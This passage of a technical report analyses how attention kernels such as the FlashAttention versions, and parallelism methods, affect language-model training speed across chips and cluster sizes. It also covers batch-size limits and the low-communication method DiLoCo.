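| GPT-2 small | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5× |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0× |

Much of the variation comes from the baseline. Megatron-LM was already about twice as fast as Hugging Face's code, so the 3.5× speedup over Hugging Face combines the effect of FlashAttention with that of Nvidia's other optimizations. The speedup over either baseline was slightly smaller for the larger GPT-2 model. Over Megatron-LM, the unrounded figures are 1.74× for the smaller model and 1.67× for the larger one.

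The speed also made longer contexts practical. GPT-2 small with a 4,096-token context trained in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM's version with a 1,024-token context, and it predicted text better. A developer can thus use a throughput gain to train a better model without any change in learning efficiency as the CEG measures it.

### A new kernel for each chip generation

FlashAttention has gone through three major revisions since 2022. The second version, from 2023, spread the work on each long sequence across more of the chip's processors. The third and fourth had to be largely rewritten to suit new hardware. The table combines figures from *Optimizing Attention for Modern Hardware*, a lecture by FlashAttention's lead author (Dao, 2026), with figures from *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026).

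| Chip | Kernel | Share of the chip's peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 70% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2 | 35–40% |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | up to about 84% |
| B200 | FlashAttention-3 | does not run |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | up to 71% |

An old kernel can run faster on a new chip. FlashAttention-2 reaches about 220 trillion FLOP/s on the A100 and 350 to 400 trillion on the H100, which is 35–40% of the H100's peak. Its speed rose only 1.6× to 1.8× between the two chips, while the peak rose 3.2×.

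FlashAttention-3 recovered most of the difference, running 1.6 to 3 times as fast as before on H100s. Part of the gain came from using new matrix instructions, because the older chip's could reach only two-thirds of the H100's peak. The rest came from keeping the matrix units busy while other units worked. According to Dao, alternating two groups of threads, so that one multiplies matrices while the other computes softmax, raised speed from 580 to 640 trillion FLOP/s. Overlapping the two operations within each group raised it to 670, and starting one block of work while finishing another raised it to 700.

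The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, lacks the H100's matrix instructions, so FlashAttention-3 can't run on it at all. Its balance between units is also different. Matrix throughput rose from about 1,000 to 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, while each processor still computes 16 exponentials per clock cycle and reads on-chip memory at the same rate. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with h = 128, the time each processor spends in the forward pass is:

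| Work | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 2,048 cycles | 1,024 cycles |
| Exponentials | 1,024 cycles | 1,024 cycles |

If a kernel did the matrix multiplications and the exponentials one after the other, the matrix units would be busy 67% of the time on an H100 but only 50% on a B200. The main bottleneck had shifted from traffic to main memory to the speed of computing exponentials.

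Zadouri and colleagues addressed this partly by computing 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general arithmetic units. The polynomial is less accurate than the dedicated hardware, but rounding to 16 bits hides nearly all of the difference. They also changed the running softmax to rescale earlier results only when the maximum has risen enough to change them by a factor of 256, which according to Dao skips 90% of the rescaling. On-chip memory traffic limited the backward pass, taking 3,328 cycles per block against 2,560 for the matrix multiplications. Pairing processors so that each loads half of a shared matrix cut the memory traffic to 2,688 cycles.

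The resulting kernel reached 1,613 trillion FLOP/s. Its forward pass was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel written in Triton, a programming language that spares engineers much of the low-level work, and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as the version of cuDNN, Nvidia's kernel library, that the team first compared it with. Newer versions of cuDNN use many of the same techniques and perform about as well.

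PyTorch's developers found that their Triton-based attention code, once close to cuDNN's speed, was far slower on Blackwell, and that they could not express the new techniques in it. Kernels may not transfer even within a generation. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels for Blackwell's consumer cards cannot fully exploit its data-center chips, which move data to the matrix units differently. Older chips also miss some gains, such as FlashAttention-3's speedup from 8-bit numbers, which is unavailable on the A100 and earlier chips, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026).

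### The newest kernel

The latest result is *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft, September 2026). Its kernel builds on FlashAttention-4's design but does less work around the matrix multiplications. For attention without masking, it replaces the running maximum with a constant, which eliminates rescaling. Across 24 test cases with contexts of up to 32,768 tokens, the kernel was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average.

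The gain was larger without masking, where the forward pass was 13.0% faster and the backward pass 10.4% faster. Most language models use causal masking, which prevents a token from attending to later ones. With causal masking, the backward pass was 8.0% faster but the forward pass was 1.5% slower. Since the backward pass does 2.5 times as much matrix work, the gain across both passes would be about 5% when training a language model. In one profiled case without masking, the matrix units were active for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so removing all idle time would make that kernel at most 3.7% faster at the same clock speed.

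Some of these improvements depend on context length. The kernel skips fully masked blocks of causal attention that a simpler kernel would compute. According to the formula Stashuk and colleagues derive, this removes 10% of the matrix work at 1,024 tokens, 1.5% at 8,192 and 0.4% at 32,768, and they turn the skipping off for the longest contexts. Other techniques do better on long contexts, because starting and finishing take up a larger share of the time on short ones. FlashAttention-4 consistently beat every alternative only from about 4,000 tokens upward.

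The gain from an optimization can also change within one chip generation. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so replacing them with simpler arithmetic helps less. Historically, fixing a new bottleneck has brought large gains, followed by smaller ones as each kernel approaches the limits of its chip. Researchers have also begun using AI agents to look for improvements on FlashAttention-4, as in *AVO* (2026).

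### Attention's share of the work

How much a faster attention kernel speeds up training follows from Amdahl's law. If an operation takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes k times as fast, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k)

The part that doesn't change sets a limit of 1/(1 − p), however fast the kernel.

For a first estimate, suppose that attention's share of the time equals its share of the FLOP. A standard Transformer layer of width d has 12d² parameters, with 4d² in the matrices that produce the queries, keys, values and attention output, and 8d² in the feed-forward network. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token takes 24d² FLOP in the forward pass, and FlashAttention doesn't speed up any of this work.

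The part it does speed up is the work on scores. With a context of s tokens, comparing one token's query with every key takes 2sd FLOP across all heads, and averaging the values takes another 2sd. Ignoring the saving from causal masking, attention's share is

p = 4sd ÷ (24d² + 4sd) = s ÷ (6d + s)

The backward pass roughly doubles both kinds of work, so the share is about the same for training as a whole. The table shows the overall speedup, by Amdahl's law, from a kernel that makes attention 3× faster. The first row uses the dimensions of GPT-2 small, and the other two use the width of GPT-3.

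| Width d | Context s | Attention's share of FLOP | Overall speedup | Limit for any kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1,024 | 18% | 1.14× | 1.22× |
| 12,288 | 2,048 | 2.7% | 1.02× | 1.03× |
| 12,288 | 131,072 | 64% | 1.74× | 2.78× |

The same 3× kernel speeds up one run by 2% and another, with the same number of parameters, by 74%. The gain depends on the ratio of context length (s) to model width (d). Attention accounts for half of the FLOP when s = 6d, which is 4,608 tokens for the narrow model and 73,728 for the wide one. If both the old and the new kernel skip the masked half of the scores, attention's share in the last row falls to 47% and the speedup to 1.46×.

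Training for more steps doesn't change the speedup, because it changes neither the context length s nor the width d. Making the model wider at a fixed context reduces the speedup. If small experiments and the final run both used an 8,192-token context, a 3× faster kernel would speed up an experiment at width 768 by 1.74×, but a final run at width 12,288 by only 1.07×. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers showed the opposite pattern, with a small gain in experiments and a large one at the frontier.

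### Why the first kernel gained more than its FLOP share

Attention's share of the FLOP gives much too low an estimate of the speedup from the original FlashAttention. GPT-2 small trained 1.74× faster with it than with Megatron-LM, although attention's 18% share of the FLOP implies a limit of 1.22×. Unfused attention is memory-bound, so it takes far more time per operation than the matrix multiplications around it. Training time fell by 43%, so if the kernel was the only relevant difference between the two programs, attention must have taken at least 43% of the time before. By the same reasoning, attention in GPT-2 medium took at least 40% of the time with 14% of the FLOP.

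The formula can allow for this. If attention takes r times as long per FLOP as the rest of the layer, its share of the time is

p = rs ÷ (6d + rs)

With a 3× kernel speedup, r = 8 reproduces the 1.74× speedup measured for GPT-2 small. Applying the same r to the two wide models gives speedups of 1.14× with 2,048 tokens and 2.65× with 131,072. These figures are only illustrations, because r would change somewhat between models. GPT-3's heads have twice as many numbers per token as GPT-2's, so its score matrices are smaller relative to the arithmetic, which lowers r, but wider layers use the chip better, which raises it. Either way, replacing unfused attention gave a larger speedup than the FLOP count suggests at every size, and the speedup still depended on s/d.

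That bonus came only once, because a good fused kernel brings r close to 1. According to Dao, FlashAttention-4 runs about as fast as ordinary matrix multiplication. Further improvements therefore speed up little more than attention's share of the FLOPs. The roughly 5% gain from the newest kernel would speed up the wide model by about 0.1% with 2,048 tokens. With 131,072 tokens, the speedup would be about 3% if the kernel's advantage holds at four times the longest context tested.

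### What two model sizes can show

Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless class FlashAttention as compute-independent, their term for scale-invariant, because it saves time and memory at every context length in the published tests and developers use it for models of all sizes. They acknowledge that it depends heavily on how GPU memory works. Since the formal CEG is 1×, they give a practical speedup of 2–4× instead. That range is for the attention computation, and a whole training run speeds up by less.

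Their own training runs, described earlier, show the difference: the speedup was about 1.3× for the model with about 50 million parameters and 1.5× for the one with about 110 million. (The smaller model's measured CEG was 1.063, but because the kernel computes the same function, the extra 6% is presumably noise.)

The speedup rose with model size, whereas the share formula predicts a fall if the larger model was wider and had the same context. One possible reason is that the formula leaves out the output layer, which scores every entry in the vocabulary and takes up much of a very small model's compute. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 entries and a 1,024-token context, the output layer would account for about half of the forward FLOP in a 6-layer model of width 512 (45 million parameters), compared with 27% in GPT-2 small. Attention's share would be almost the same in both, at 12%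 and 13%. Counting the output layer therefore removes the predicted fall but doesn't explain the rise. Fixed overhead, such as loading data and launching kernels, could also reduce the speedup in the smaller model.

Something besides parameter count probably changed between the two runs. Without FlashAttention, the larger model took 4.6 times as long for the same number of steps, although it had only about 2.2 times as many parameters. The output layer can't explain the difference, because its parameters are already in the total. A longer context, more tokens per step or slower memory-bound operations could have contributed.

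The kernel saved time in both runs, but by a different factor at each model size. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and even the larger model is about 1,600 times smaller than GPT-3. Extrapolating from them would suggest that FlashAttention becomes steadily more valuable as models grow, but attention accounts for under 3% of the FLOPs in a GPT-3-sized model with a short context.

The label "compute-independent" is also imprecise for learning-efficiency gains. Sanderson and colleagues apply it to layer normalization and rotary position encoding, whose CEGs fell from 1.84× and 1.87× in the smaller model to 1.42× and 1.35× in the larger. The label seems to mean that a method helped at both sizes, but a growth model with a single software multiplier requires the method to have helped by the same factor at both.

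The study also drew criticism in online discussion, mainly for its conclusion that the largest advances need large amounts of compute to develop. Critics objected that researchers first found the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention in small experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Multi-query attention shares keys and values among heads to make trained models cheaper to run, so a test of training loss can't measure its main benefit. The study reported a 12× inference speedup from the original paper on the method but did not test inference itself. The critics argued that small experiments are still useful if they can predict what will work at large scale, which is possible when a gain changes predictably with scale.

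That objection is especially strong for kernels. Predicting how a learning-efficiency gain scales means extrapolating loss curves over many orders of magnitude. For an attention kernel on one chip, engineers can measure p and k directly by timing a few training steps at the intended width and context, then calculate the speedup before committing to a long run.

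## Parallel training and utilization as clusters grow

A test on one chip doesn't show how fast a run on thousands will be, because those chips must also exchange data and wait for one another. Developers have to use many chips to train large models. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 GB at two bytes each, more than four A100s can hold, and Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) that training it on a single V100 would take 288 years. The methods for dividing up the work, called forms of parallelism, increase throughput, but how much they help depends heavily on the number of chips.

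### What each method splits and sends

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch, the set of tokens used for one parameter update. Each GPU calculates gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter. Before the update, the GPUs average their gradients using an all-reduce, which adds up numbers from many GPUs and gives every GPU the total.

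Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every GPU stores the same parameters, gradients and optimizer states (running averages that the optimizer keeps for each parameter). Sharded data parallelism, often called ZeRO or FSDP after two implementations, gives each GPU only a slice of them. Slicing the gradients and optimizer states adds no communication, because an all-reduce already consists of two steps. The first gives each GPU the totals for its own slice, and the second distributes the slices to every GPU. Each GPU can update its slice of the parameters between the two steps. If the parameters are sliced as well, the GPUs have to gather each layer's parameters shortly before using them.

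Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs, which work on the same tokens at once. *Megatron-LM* (2019) used a simple version to train a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, each running at 76% of the speed of a GPU working alone. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a different set of layers, and activations pass from one set of layers to the next. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPUs that hold its experts.

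| Method | What it splits | What the GPUs exchange | Can arithmetic hide the exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients, once per step | Mostly |
| Sharded data | The batch and the stored model | Gradients and parameters | Mostly, if the GPUs fetch parameters early |
| Tensor | Matrices within a layer | Activations, four times per layer | Only with special kernels |
| Pipeline | Groups of layers | Activations between stages | Partly, but GPUs also wait for work |
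| Expert | Experts | Activations of each token | Partly |

Large runs combine these methods and match them to the network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model with 405 billion parameters, describes servers of eight GPUs, with faster links inside each server than between servers. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside a server and used data parallelism across the most distant GPUs. For very long contexts it added context parallelism, which splits each sequence of tokens among GPUs.

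### When arithmetic can hide communication

GPUs can send data while they calculate. Communication therefore adds time only if it takes longer than the arithmetic done at the same time, or if the next operation can't start without the result.

For data parallelism, the balance depends on the number of tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that in an all-reduce each GPU receives about two numbers for every entry in the sum, however many GPUs take part. A replica (one complete copy of the model) performs 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

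FLOP per number received = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (2 × parameters) = 3 × tokens per replica

The number of parameters cancels out. An H100 doing 400 trillion useful FLOP/s, with a 50 GB per second network link, does 8,000 FLOP in the time it takes to receive one byte, or 16,000 per 16-bit number. Each replica then needs at least 5,300 tokens per step to hide its communication. This is a best case, since it assumes full network speed and perfect overlap.

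For tensor parallelism, the balance depends on the width of the model. The forward and backward passes through a layer of width d take a total of 72d² FLOP per token, shared among t GPUs. Narayanan and colleagues calculate that each GPU exchanges 8d(t − 1)/t numbers per token in each layer. Each GPU therefore performs 9d/(t − 1) FLOP per number exchanged. The table applies this ratio to eight H100s at the same speed as before, assuming bandwidth in each direction of 450 GB per second inside a server and 50 GB per second between servers.

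| Width of the model | Communication time as a share of arithmetic time, inside a server | The same, between servers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 34% | 304% |
| 12,288 | 11% | 101% |
| 25,600 | 5% | 49% |

Most of this time is hard to overlap with computation because the next operation needs the result. Tensor parallelism between servers would halve the training speed of a model as wide as GPT-3. Within a server, it slows training less as models get wider.

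Engineers can hide more communication by changing the order of the work. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from ByteDance and Peking University, describes a training system for more than 10,000 GPUs. For data parallelism, the system fetches the first parameters while it loads the data for the next step. For pipeline parallelism, it separates sending from receiving so that a slow receive doesn't hold up a send. For tensor parallelism, it splits each matrix multiplication into pieces and transfers one piece while calculating another. On 256 GPUs, these three changes raised MFU from 53.3% to 59.5%.

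Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to network layout. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes servers with eight B200s, where links inside each server carry up to 14.4 TB per second in both directions combined, while links between servers carry 0.4 TB per second each way. MFU can therefore change sharply depending on whether a token's experts are all in one server.

### Idle time in a pipeline

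A pipeline sends little data, but its stages have to wait for one another. If the whole batch went through at once, only one stage would be working at any moment. Developers cut the batch into microbatches so the second stage can process one microbatch while the first stage processes the next.

Let there be p stages and m microbatches, and let one unit of time be what a stage needs for the forward and backward passes of one microbatch. Every stage has m units of work. In the forward pass, the last stage must wait until the first microbatch has passed through the p − 1 stages before it. In the backward pass, the first stage waits in the same way. Each stage spends p − 1 units idle in total, so the whole step takes m + p − 1 units and

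idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

Narayanan and colleagues divide the idle time by the working time instead, which gives (p − 1)/m.

Meta trained Llama 3 with 16 pipeline stages. On 8,192 GPUs, each replica received 32 sequences per step. If every sequence is one microbatch, the formula gives an idle fraction of 15/47, or 32%. Meta then doubled the cluster to 16,384 GPUs and kept the batch size the same, so each replica received 16 sequences. The formula then gives an idle fraction of 15/31, or 48%.

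Meta avoided most of this loss by interleaving, a schedule that gives each GPU several separate groups of layers instead of one block. With v groups per GPU, the first microbatch reaches every GPU sooner, and the idle fraction falls to (p − 1)/(vm + p − 1). With eight groups, the idle time would be 5.5% on the smaller cluster and 10.5% on the larger. Interleaving requires about v times as much communication between stages. A "zero-bubble" schedule can reduce idle time further by filling it with the part of the backward pass that no other stage is waiting for. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this schedule needs at least 2p − 1 microbatches and about twice as much memory as interleaving.

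Smaller microbatches would also fill the pipeline, but they make the matrix multiplications less efficient. Narayanan and colleagues measured up to 1.3 times the throughput on a single GPU with larger microbatches. The remaining way to fill the pipeline is to use a larger batch.

### The critical batch size

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but beyond some point the extra accuracy is of little use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from earlier work, in which b is the batch size and b_noise is a constant that reflects how noisy the gradients are:

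progress per step = maximum progress per step ÷ (1 + b_noise/b)

For a fixed amount of progress, the number of steps a run needs is proportional to 1 + b_noise/b and the number of tokens is proportional to b + b_noise, where b is the batch size and b_noise is the critical batch size.

| Batch size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ of critical | 5× | 1.25× |
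| Critical | 2× | 2× |
| 4 × critical | 1.25× | 5× |

Suppose a developer quadruples the batch size and the number of GPUs together, so that each step takes the same time. Moving from a quarter of the critical batch size to the critical batch size makes training 2.5 times as fast. Another quadrupling makes it only 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times as many tokens. Utilization can still be very high in the second case because the GPUs are busy, but much of their work no longer improves the model.

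The critical size rises as a model improves, because a better model needs more data to reveal its remaining errors. Llama 3's batch accordingly grew from 4 million tokens to 8 million and then 16 million during training. How fast the critical size rises with scale is less certain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive growth proportional to training compute to the power of 1/6, while a DeepSeek study reported a power of 0.33. With 1,000 times the compute, the batch could be 3.2 times as large under the first rule and about 10 times as large under the second.

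Neither is fast enough to keep every chip as busy as before. If compute grows 1,000-fold and is split equally between parameters and data, the model has about 32 times as many parameters. Finishing the run in the same time on the same type of chip then requires 1,000 times as many chips. Each chip does only a tenth to a third as much arithmetic per step as before.

### Growing the model with the cluster

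Utilization can still rise when the model and batch grow along with the cluster. Narayanan and colleagues measured this on A100s. Their utilization figures count recomputed operations, so the table also gives an approximate MFU, equal to three-quarters of each figure.

| Parameters | Model width | GPUs | Share of peak, as published | Approximate MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2,304 | 32 | 44% | 33% |
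| 18.4 billion | 6,144 | 256 | 43% | 32% |
| 145.6 billion | 12,288 | 1,536 | 47% | 36% |
| 1,008 billion | 25,600 | 3,072 | 52% | 39% |

The paper attributes the rise in utilization to larger matrix multiplications, which more than offset the extra communication. The batch also grew from 512 to 3,072 sequences, which helped keep the pipelines full.

The same effect makes very small models inefficient. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, gives an MFU of about one-eighth for a 160-million-parameter model on four H100s. The model processed more than 660,000 tokens per second, the most in the family, but fixed overhead took up much of the time. Small experiments may therefore have the most to gain from reducing overhead and the least from reducing communication.

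*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite trend with model size. In tests on models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, larger models spent more time on communication that didn't overlap with computation, and utilization fell.

The two results are compatible. Fernandez and colleagues relied mainly on sharded data parallelism, in which communication and arithmetic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a larger model has no inherent advantage. Narayanan and colleagues used tensor parallelism inside each server, where a wider model does more arithmetic per number exchanged. They also increased the batch size. So whether utilization rises with model size depends on how the developer divides the work.

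### Adding chips to a fixed job

When developers add chips but keep the model and batch size the same, each chip does less work between data exchanges with the other chips.

| Job | Batch per step | GPUs | MFU | Speedup from the added GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 768 sequences | 256 → 1,024 | 65.3% → 59.0% | 3.6× from 4× |
| MegaScale, 175 billion parameters | 6,144 sequences | 3,072 → 12,288 | 59.1% → 55.2% | 3.7× from 4× |
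| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 16 million tokens | 8,192 → 16,384 | 43% → 41% | 1.9× from 2× |
| Fernandez and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 32 sequences | 16 → 256 | 40% → under 15% | under 6× from 16× |

The last job lost by far the most utilization. Its batch had only 32 sequences for 256 GPUs, so eight GPUs had to share each sequence. Meta likewise attributes Llama 3's smaller drop in utilization to each replica having less data per step.

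Enlarging the batch as GPUs are added doesn't always prevent the loss. In another test, Fernandez and colleagues gave every H100 a fixed load of two 4,096-token sequences and used only sharded data parallelism. From 128 to 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times as many GPUs did about 10 times as much work. Power draw per GPU fell by only 6%, because idle GPUs still used nearly as much electricity. The load of 8,192 tokens per GPU was above the ideal threshold of 5,300, but gathering parameters took longer on larger clusters because the software passes slices of the parameters around a ring, and each additional GPU adds a delay.

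Newer chips made the problem worse. Using the best division of work for each chip, Fernandez and colleagues measured an MFU of 59.7% on A100s and 40.8% on H100s. Peak arithmetic speed more than tripled from the A100 to the H100, while the links inside a server became only 1.5 times as fast and the network between servers twice as fast. Useful work per chip still rose about 2.2-fold, from 186 to 404 trillion FLOP/s.

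Reports from 2025 and 2026 show a wide range:

| Model | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance | 128 H100s | 56% |
| Apertus 70B | 4,096 Grace Hopper modules | about 33% |
| Beam | 6,144 GB300s | 21% in steady running |
| EngGPT2 | A100s | 21% on average, 31% at best |

The first figure comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, and the last from *EngGPT2* (2026). The figure for Apertus, a Swiss language model, combines two reports. *Apertus* (2025) estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 15 trillion tokens, and *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports 723 tokens per second per GPU. Multiplying the compute per token by this speed gives 325 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, or 33% of the chip's peak. The team expects a repeat of the run to take about 90 days including overheads, which would lower average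 utilization to about 21%.

The larger clusters in this list have lower utilization, but the runs also differ in chip, model and software. The Apertus team's scaling test is better evidence. As the team scaled from 32 to 4,096 GPUs, the 70-billion-parameter model kept about 80% of its speed per GPU. To do this, the team had to tune the network and change how it split the model, because profiling had revealed many small, inefficient exchanges.

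### Methods that pay only on large clusters

These measurements track utilization as clusters grow. They don't show how much a parallelism method speeds up training, which is the speed with the method divided by the speed without it on the same cluster. That speedup can rise steeply as clusters grow, even if utilization hardly changes.

Narayanan and colleagues trained a GPT-3-sized model both with ZeRO-3, a form of data parallelism that shards the parameters, gradients and optimizer states across GPUs, and with their own combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism. The batch size stayed at 1,536 sequences. The training times are estimates for 300 billion tokens.

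| GPUs | ZeRO-3 alone | Combined parallelism | Gain | Share of peak with combined parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 90 days | 84 days | 1.06× | 49% |
| 768 | 74 days | 43 days | 1.7× | 48% |
| 1,536 | 74 days | 23 days | 3.2× | 45% |

With ZeRO-3 alone, the second doubling of the cluster saved no time. Utilization under combined parallelism fell only slightly, while its advantage over ZeRO-3 alone grew from 6% to more than a factor of three. The utilization column alone doesn't show this growth. ZeRO-3 can also be combined with tensor parallelism, which might have narrowed the gap.

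The same method would bring no benefit when training a small model on eight GPUs, because data parallelism alone would hide its communication. Fernandez and colleagues found a similar pattern for tensor parallelism. Sharded data parallelism hid most of its communication on up to 128 H100s. Adding tensor parallelism on 2,048 H100s raised throughput by 52.6%, partly because it shortened each ring of GPUs.

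MegaScale's advantage over Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, also grew with the cluster, though less. With 768 sequences per step, it rose from 1.23× on 256 GPUs to 1.32× on 1,024. With 6,144 sequences, it was 1.21× on 3,072 GPUs and 1.34× on 12,288. The gain was larger on 1,024 GPUs than on 3,072, so the amount of work per GPU mattered more than the number of GPUs. A developer could therefore test some large-cluster methods cheaply by running a small cluster with an even smaller batch. (Not all of MegaScale's gain comes from communication. In the tests on 256 GPUs, 5.6 of the 17.6 percentage points came from changes to the model's design.)

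A small test can't reproduce the delays of a very large network. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's communication software for Llama 4, which has to work across several buildings. Messages to another rack in the same zone take 7 times as long as messages within a rack. Messages to another zone take 15 times as long, and messages to another building take 30 times as long. The new software shortened training steps by up to 12%. It also made jobs start up to 11 times as fast on 96,000 GPUs, though faster startup hardly matters on eight GPUs.

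The value of fast failure recovery depends even more on cluster size. Llama 3's training on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 2,100 GPU-days. At the same rate, a job on eight GPUs would fail once in nearly nine months, and a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every half hour. The largest job would make almost no progress without fast automatic recovery, which the smallest would seldom need.

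The benefit of all these methods depends on the number of chips in one job. A developer who uses 10,000 GPUs to run 1,250 separate experiments on eight GPUs each gets almost no benefit, but may need these methods to complete a single run on all 10,000.

### Where data movement would limit training

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how far training could be parallelized with existing methods. They simplified the Transformer to a stack of large matrix multiplications and assumed 20 training tokens per parameter and a three-month run. In their model, the number of layers grows with the number of parameters to the power of 0.27, and the critical batch size grows with compute to the power of 1/6. For each training size, a program tried every way of dividing the work and chose the fastest. They ignored failures and assumed that tokens divide evenly among experts, which makes the results optimistic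 in those respects.

They defined the limit of efficient scaling as the point where MFU falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain:

| Chip | Limit for dense models |
|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| H100 with fast server-type links across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| The same, with delays cut to a tenth | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

The H100 reaches its limit slightly earlier than the A100 because its arithmetic improved more than its connections did, the same reason Fernandez and colleagues give. For sparse models, the limit on H100s is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs to reach about 10²⁸ FLOP in roughly three years if training compute kept growing by 4.2× a year.

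Beyond the limit, more GPUs still help at first. While bandwidth is the constraint, utilization is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the cluster's size, so ten times as many GPUs do about five times as much work. Eventually latency, the minimum delay of each operation, becomes the constraint, and more GPUs no longer help.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the latency limit by assuming that each matrix multiplication, including its communication, takes at least 9 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs 400 of them in sequence per step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. A three-month run therefore has time for at most about 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on at most 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which is the right amount for 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the largest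 possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Both limits rise with the square of the ratio of batch size to number of layers, so doubling the batch at the same depth quadruples the largest possible run. If the critical batch size grows as DeepSeek reported, the point where utilization falls moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Uncertainty about batch sizes therefore shifts this point by five orders of magnitude, far more than any hardware improvement in the table. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the higher figure rather optimistic.

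### Whether a low-communication method improves with scale

Another way past these limits is to communicate less often. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, trains several replicas separately, for example in different data centers. After a set number of steps, it averages their changes and uses the average to update a shared model, from which all the replicas continue. The replicas diverge between exchanges, so communicating less often may reduce learning efficiency somewhat.

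Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested how this cost changes with scale. They tuned DiLoCo (usually with 30 steps between exchanges) and ordinary data parallelism separately on models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They then used settings predicted from these models to train models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

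DiLoCo could greatly reduce the bandwidth needed for training. In a simulation of a 405-billion-parameter model, data parallelism needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits per second to spend half its time calculating, while DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 2.0 gigabits per second.

The table converts their losses into compute using their fitted curve for data parallelism. It shows how much more compute DiLoCo used than data parallelism would have needed for the same loss.

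| Parameters | Two replicas | Four replicas | Eight replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 10% more | 35% more | 90% more |
| 2.4 billion | 3% less | 6% more | 25% more |
| 10 billion | 4% less | 6% more | not tested |

The penalty for using eight replicas falls steeply as models grow to 2.4 billion parameters. A developer who tested the method only on the smallest model in the table would probably reject it, even though it becomes much more attractive at larger scale.

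The results for the larger models confirm only part of the trend. Charles and colleagues fitted separate curves for each number of replicas, which imply that DiLoCo should overtake data parallelism at about 2.5 billion parameters with two replicas and 4 billion with four. The prediction for two replicas held. With four, DiLoCo's loss was still 0.29% higher at 10 billion parameters, and the gap had stopped shrinking, since it was 0.26% at 2.4 billion and 0.27% at 4 billion. (The paper prints 0.18% for the 4-billion model, but the losses it lists give 0.27%.) Better tuning might close the gap, because the team did not tune the two largest models directly.

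DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than data parallelism. According to the fitted curves, its best batch size with two replicas is about twice as large at 1 billion parameters and more than three times as large at 10 billion. If that trend continues, DiLoCo would loosen the limit on batch size as well as reduce the need for bandwidth. Even with a single replica, which saves no communication, DiLoCo reached a slightly lower loss than data parallelism at every size tested, so part of its benefit is a learning-efficiency gain.

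## Changes that alter both speed and learning

Like DiLoCo, several more widely used changes affect both speed and learning, including low-precision arithmetic and mixture-of-experts. For these, the time saved in reaching a given loss is a product of two factors:

speedup to a given loss = (new FLOP/s ÷ old FLOP/s) × (old FLOP needed ÷ new FLOP needed)

The second factor is the CEG, which is 1 for a pure throughput gain. If the CEG is some other constant, a developer can still combine the two factors into a single multiplier. This no longer works if either factor varies with scale.

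### How 8-bit and 4-bit numbers work

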